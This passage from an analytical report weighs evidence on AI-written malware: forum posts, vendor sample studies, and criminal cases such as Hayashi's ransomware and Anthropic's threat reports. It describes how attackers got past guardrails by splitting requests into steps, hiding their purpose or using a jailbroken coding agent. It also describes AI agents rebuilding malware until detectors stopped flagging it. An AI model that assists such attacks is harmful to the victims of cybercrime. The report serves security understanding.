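In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and about one in five of all those with AI needed three or more follow-ups. The refusals made participants less efficient, so models without guardrails might have helped them more. But Che and colleagues found that models rarely refused requests made one step at a time, even when they recognised the safety concern in a separate evaluation. So Mulgrew's general approach still worked about two years later.

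Any guardrails Claude Code had in the retest did not stop it from finishing RAND's challenges. This is weak evidence about how it would respond to a request to attack a real company, because capture-the-flag exercises are normal in security training and a developer has good reason to allow them. According to Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index*, by late October 2026 every leading American provider the consultancy tested restricted autonomous attacks through refusals, platform screening or specially authorised access. Models that refused to carry out an attack might still be able to find software flaws.

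Developers also look beyond single requests when they assess risk. In a 2026 analysis of 832 cases from accounts it had banned, Anthropic concluded that the old ways of telling dangerous users from less dangerous ones worked less well now that AI could link many stages of an attack. It therefore scores the risk of a whole operation. It expects the software that attackers build around a model to be a better sign of who is most dangerous than the number of techniques they use.

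These measures work only on models that a developer controls. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that guardrails will fail in the long term because people will share open models that have no guardrails and run on their own computers. The essay rates such models as already equal to the leading companies' best, but its argument holds even if they are weaker. The models that solved RAND's challenges were available by April 2026, so an open model could lag well behind the newest ones and still supply the skill the novices in the trial lacked.

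## What has been seen of AI-written malware in use

Criminals were sharing code written by ChatGPT three months before Mulgrew published his demonstration. Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023), which came out on 6 January, describes three posts on underground hacking forums, all from the last eleven days of December 2022.

One poster had asked ChatGPT to recreate malware described in published research. He shared a script that searched a computer for 12 common file types, including Office documents, PDFs and images, and sent copies to a server. Check Point examined the script and confirmed it was a basic file stealer. It had a similar purpose to Mulgrew's program, but it did not hide or even encrypt the stolen files. The poster had previously shared attack scripts and a phishing program, so he could already code. Check Point thought he was showing less technical criminals what they could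 do.

Another poster, who called himself USDoD, said that his script was the first he had written and that ChatGPT had helped him finish it. The script encrypted files, and Check Point warned that someone who fixed its errors could turn it into ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. Check Point judged that USDoD was not a developer, but he was a well-regarded forum member who sold stolen databases and access to hacked companies. The remaining post showed code for a dark web marketplace, which is not malware.

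Check Point concluded that many criminals using OpenAI's tools had "no development skills at all". Only USDoD clearly fits that description, and his script still had errors. Check Point named no victims of the code. Four days after the report, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2023) wrote in *ChatGPT-Written Malware* that the code "isn't that good", but that it gave less skilled hackers new capabilities and that the technology would improve.

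The following month, Hutchins called such posts "circular reporting" on MalwareTech. He argued that security companies had spent months promoting ChatGPT as a hacking tool, criminals had started discussing it as a result, and people then cited the discussions as proof. Every example he had seen came from someone selling access to ChatGPT, someone who could already code and wanted attention, or someone who couldn't code and was asking why a snippet didn't work. Check Point's evidence largely fits this description. The file stealer's author could code, and USDoD, who could not, had posted a faulty script. Hype can explain why criminals were posting, but it can't explain away the file stealer, which Check Point had examined.

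Schneier and Hutchins disagreed more about the future. Hutchins also expected the models to improve, but he thought better filters would keep them out of reach of the least skilled. Three years later, Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found that most forum users still asked AI for malware "as if entering a query in a search engine". VoidLink, the strongest case it had observed, stood out because someone with expertise had used AI methodically.

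### Two collections of samples

Forum posts show that criminals are interested in AI, but they don't show how much AI-written malware reaches victims. Two security companies published larger collections of samples in 2026, and their results at first appear to conflict.

Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, searched its records of customers' computers for 405 samples of AI-linked malware. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) reports that 12 of them, or 3 per cent, appeared in those records, and that the company's products had detected all 12.

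The samples came from Palo Alto's own analysis service, VirusTotal and published research. Unit 42 included any file in which AI was a working part, helped with delivery or appeared only in the branding, so a program with "ChatGPT" in its filename could qualify. The other 97 per cent were mostly researchers' proofs of concept, samples that organisations had uploaded to test their defences, and ordinary malware posing as an AI product. Researchers' demonstrations end up in public collections, as Mulgrew's did when he uploaded it to VirusTotal. The 3 per cent therefore reflects the contents of those collections more than how often criminals use AI.

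Not all 12 files were known to be AI-written. Most were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers think a language model partly wrote. Unit 42 included another file only because it arrived alongside AI-themed bait.

The search would also miss new versions of known malware, because Unit 42 identified each sample by its hash, a fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. Mulgrew expected criminals to ask a chatbot for a new version before each attack.

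The report appeared in August 2026, but its records from customers' computers cover only December 2024 to June 2025, so they can't show what attackers did with the much better coding agents that followed. The perfect detection rate is also limited, because it covers only files that someone had already linked to AI and malware. Malware that got past Palo Alto's products and that nobody else noticed would not have been among the 405 samples.

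The security company Arctic Wolf searched malware repositories for code that looked AI-written. Its rules picked out traces such as emoji, tutorial-style comments and leftover citation markers, as well as programs that contact an AI service when they run. The rules matched 22,331 files between February 2025 and February 2026. When Arctic Wolf collected the files, 39 per cent had not been flagged by any signature-based scanner. The company linked only 1.4 per cent, or about 310 files, to known groups or targeted attacks, and attributed the overwhelming majority to "unknown or lower-skill actors".

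This method is more likely to detect code by careless programmers, because a skilled one can delete the comments and emoji. Compiling code into a finished program also usually removes comments. Some of the matches may be scripts that people wrote without AI. Emoji in one type of Windows script accounted for 30 per cent of the matches, and human programmers use emoji too.

An unknown author may still be skilled. Arctic Wolf points out that AI makes malware harder to attribute, because the code reflects the model's style more than the programmer's. That would keep the 1.4 per cent low even if experienced groups had written many of the files.

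The 39 per cent figure should be read with similar caution, since some of the files never worked. Several tried to load a well-known hacking program as if it were a code library and crashed before doing any harm, so a scanner that missed them put no one at risk. Arctic Wolf describes the broken files as a small subset, but its analysts examined only 92 files by hand, chosen for variety and novelty. That sample can't show how many of the 22,331 files were working malware.

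Arctic Wolf also reports a surge in AI-assisted malware after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap R1 model in January 2025. Its monthly count rose from 155 files in February to 1,441 in March. But the count started after R1's release, so it has no earlier baseline. From March onwards, the count fluctuated between about 1,300 and 2,500 without rising steadily, even though AI models were improving quickly. Arctic Wolf says the monthly figures are incomplete, and newer models may leave fewer of the traces its rules detect.

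Both companies sell detection products, and both conclude that AI-written malware is real but products like theirs can deal with it. Unit 42's finding that most of its samples never reached a customer is somewhat more credible because a security company has little to gain from playing down a threat.

### What a clean scan means

The two results are compatible. Arctic Wolf's 39 per cent concerns whether signature-based scanners recognised a file, while Unit 42's 12 out of 12 concerns whether a full security product, which also monitors behaviour, raised an alert. New code can evade signature-based scanners and still trigger an alert from a full product.

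One of Unit 42's 12 samples, a fake recipe app, reached more than 50 organisations. It carried a digital signature, which normally identifies a program's trusted publisher, so the security product's examination of the file did not flag it at first. The product blocked the app after other checks found that the publisher was unusual for the organisation and that the file's contents appeared to be packed or encrypted. When Arctic Wolf ran some of its samples in a laboratory, its own software similarly stopped most of them before they started and detected suspicious behaviour at several later stages.

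A clean VirusTotal scan therefore doesn't prove that an unfamiliar file is safe, since the file could be harmless, broken, or malicious but new. If roughly 39 per cent of AI-written malware is unrecognised at first, Mulgrew's final count of zero flags was an ordinary result for new code.

Behavioural detection can also fail or work too late. VPN Central's *IBM finds ‘Slopoly,’ likely AI-generated malware linked to Hive0163 ransomware attack* describes a program that IBM considered technically mediocre and probably AI-written. It still gave a ransomware group access to a server for more than a week.

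A Russian espionage operation that used Anthropic's model Claude poses a more serious challenge. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the group had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its malware, and rebuild it until they no longer did. Mulgrew had done something similar by hand, using VirusTotal. Anthropic thinks capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", get around traditional detections faster than defenders can produce them. Unit 42's statement that AI "does not evade detection" is based on records that end about six months before the period Anthropic covers.

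### What the attackers could already do

Reports of real attacks often leave out what the attacker could have done without AI, but Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* gives unusually good clues. Huntress, a security company, investigated an intrusion on 3 June 2026 in which the attacker logged in to a company's server with stolen credentials and ran an AI-written script to map its network. The script's title included the words "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that the attacker had repeatedly pasted error messages back into a chatbot. The script also still contained a made-up server name that the AI had supplied as an example.

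The attacker apparently didn't read the code closely, but already had working credentials and knew what to do next. About half an hour later, the attacker brought in a legitimate tool for copying large amounts of data. Huntress says that AI "isn't changing the game by any means" in this incident, yet concludes that it lowers the barrier to cybercrime. The evidence better supports the first statement, since ready-made programs for mapping networks had existed for years and the attacker could have downloaded one instead of using AI. TechRadar's *Vibe coded threats shift again* reports that the intruders copied data before defenders detected and removed them. Neither Huntress nor TechRadar says how much they took.

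The criminal case most like Mulgrew's experiment is that of Ryuki Hayashi, a man from Kawasaki, Japan, who used several AI systems to make ransomware at home around 31 March 2023. The Japan News' *Man in Japan arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024) reports that he hid his purpose from the systems and combined their answers. He told police, "I thought I could do anything if I asked AI." Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI* says the work took him less than six hours, compared with Mulgrew's four.

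In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court convicted Hayashi of creating a computer virus. *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware*, a post by the blogger Dissent (2024), relayed reports that he received a three-year sentence, suspended for four years. He had reportedly never used the program, and police knew of no damage. They found it after arresting him over a fraudulently obtained SIM card. The press described Hayashi as unemployed, but he could still have known how to program. It is also unclear from these reports whether anyone tested the ransomware. The conviction shows that he made it with AI's help, but it is weak evidence that AI can replace skill.

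Japanese teenagers have done more damage, though their programs attacked companies' online services and did not have to run on a victim's computer. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports that police accused a boy in Osaka of taking about 7.25 million membership records using a program he had created with ChatGPT. He admitted the charges and said it was fun to find vulnerabilities, which suggests some familiarity with hacking, but Jiji doesn't say how well he could code.

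In July 2026 police arrested a 15-year-old over an attack that disrupted the anime service Bandai Channel and cancelled 46,812 of its accounts. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupts Bandai Channel, 46,000 Accounts Affected* (2026) states that he used ChatGPT to help create the program. Hiru News reported that, by the boy's own account, he wrote the code himself, found it slow, and asked ChatGPT to help him finish it in another programming language. AI made his attack faster, but he could evidently have written some version of it alone.

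The best evidence of someone depending on AI to write malware comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a seller in Britain who used Claude to develop ransomware and offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. The seller appeared unable to write the encryption or fix faults without Claude. Anthropic could follow the seller's requests in detail, so it could judge their abilities better than investigators who have only a finished program, but it still had to infer what the seller could have done without Claude. Anthropic named no buyers or victims from before it banned the account.

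The same report describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well but still relied heavily on Claude to write malware. Another user ran an extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations, with some ransom demands above $500,000. That user gave Claude's coding agent detailed instructions on how to attack, so they were not a beginner who knew only what result they wanted.

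Anthropic's 2026 report goes further, with the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its examples only partly support this. One group included two computing students, one of whom had been an intern at a security company. A lone political activist got into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations and stole data including party donors' records, but had also built specialised tools and used a previously undocumented flaw. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they "aren't typical misuse", so they can't show how often complete beginners succeed. The novice who breached 14 companies with Claude and Codex, as Fadilpašić reported in June 2026, is closer to what the heading describes.

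Anthropic's cases more strongly support another of its conclusions, that AI has changed the economics of attacks. The methods were mostly familiar, but one person could now do work that had needed a team. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) describes a smaller case, in which a criminal used Google's coding agent to rebuild the system that controlled a network of infected computers in six minutes. Researchers who studied the code found it straightforward, with no attempt to evade detection, and estimated that an experienced developer could have written it within a day.
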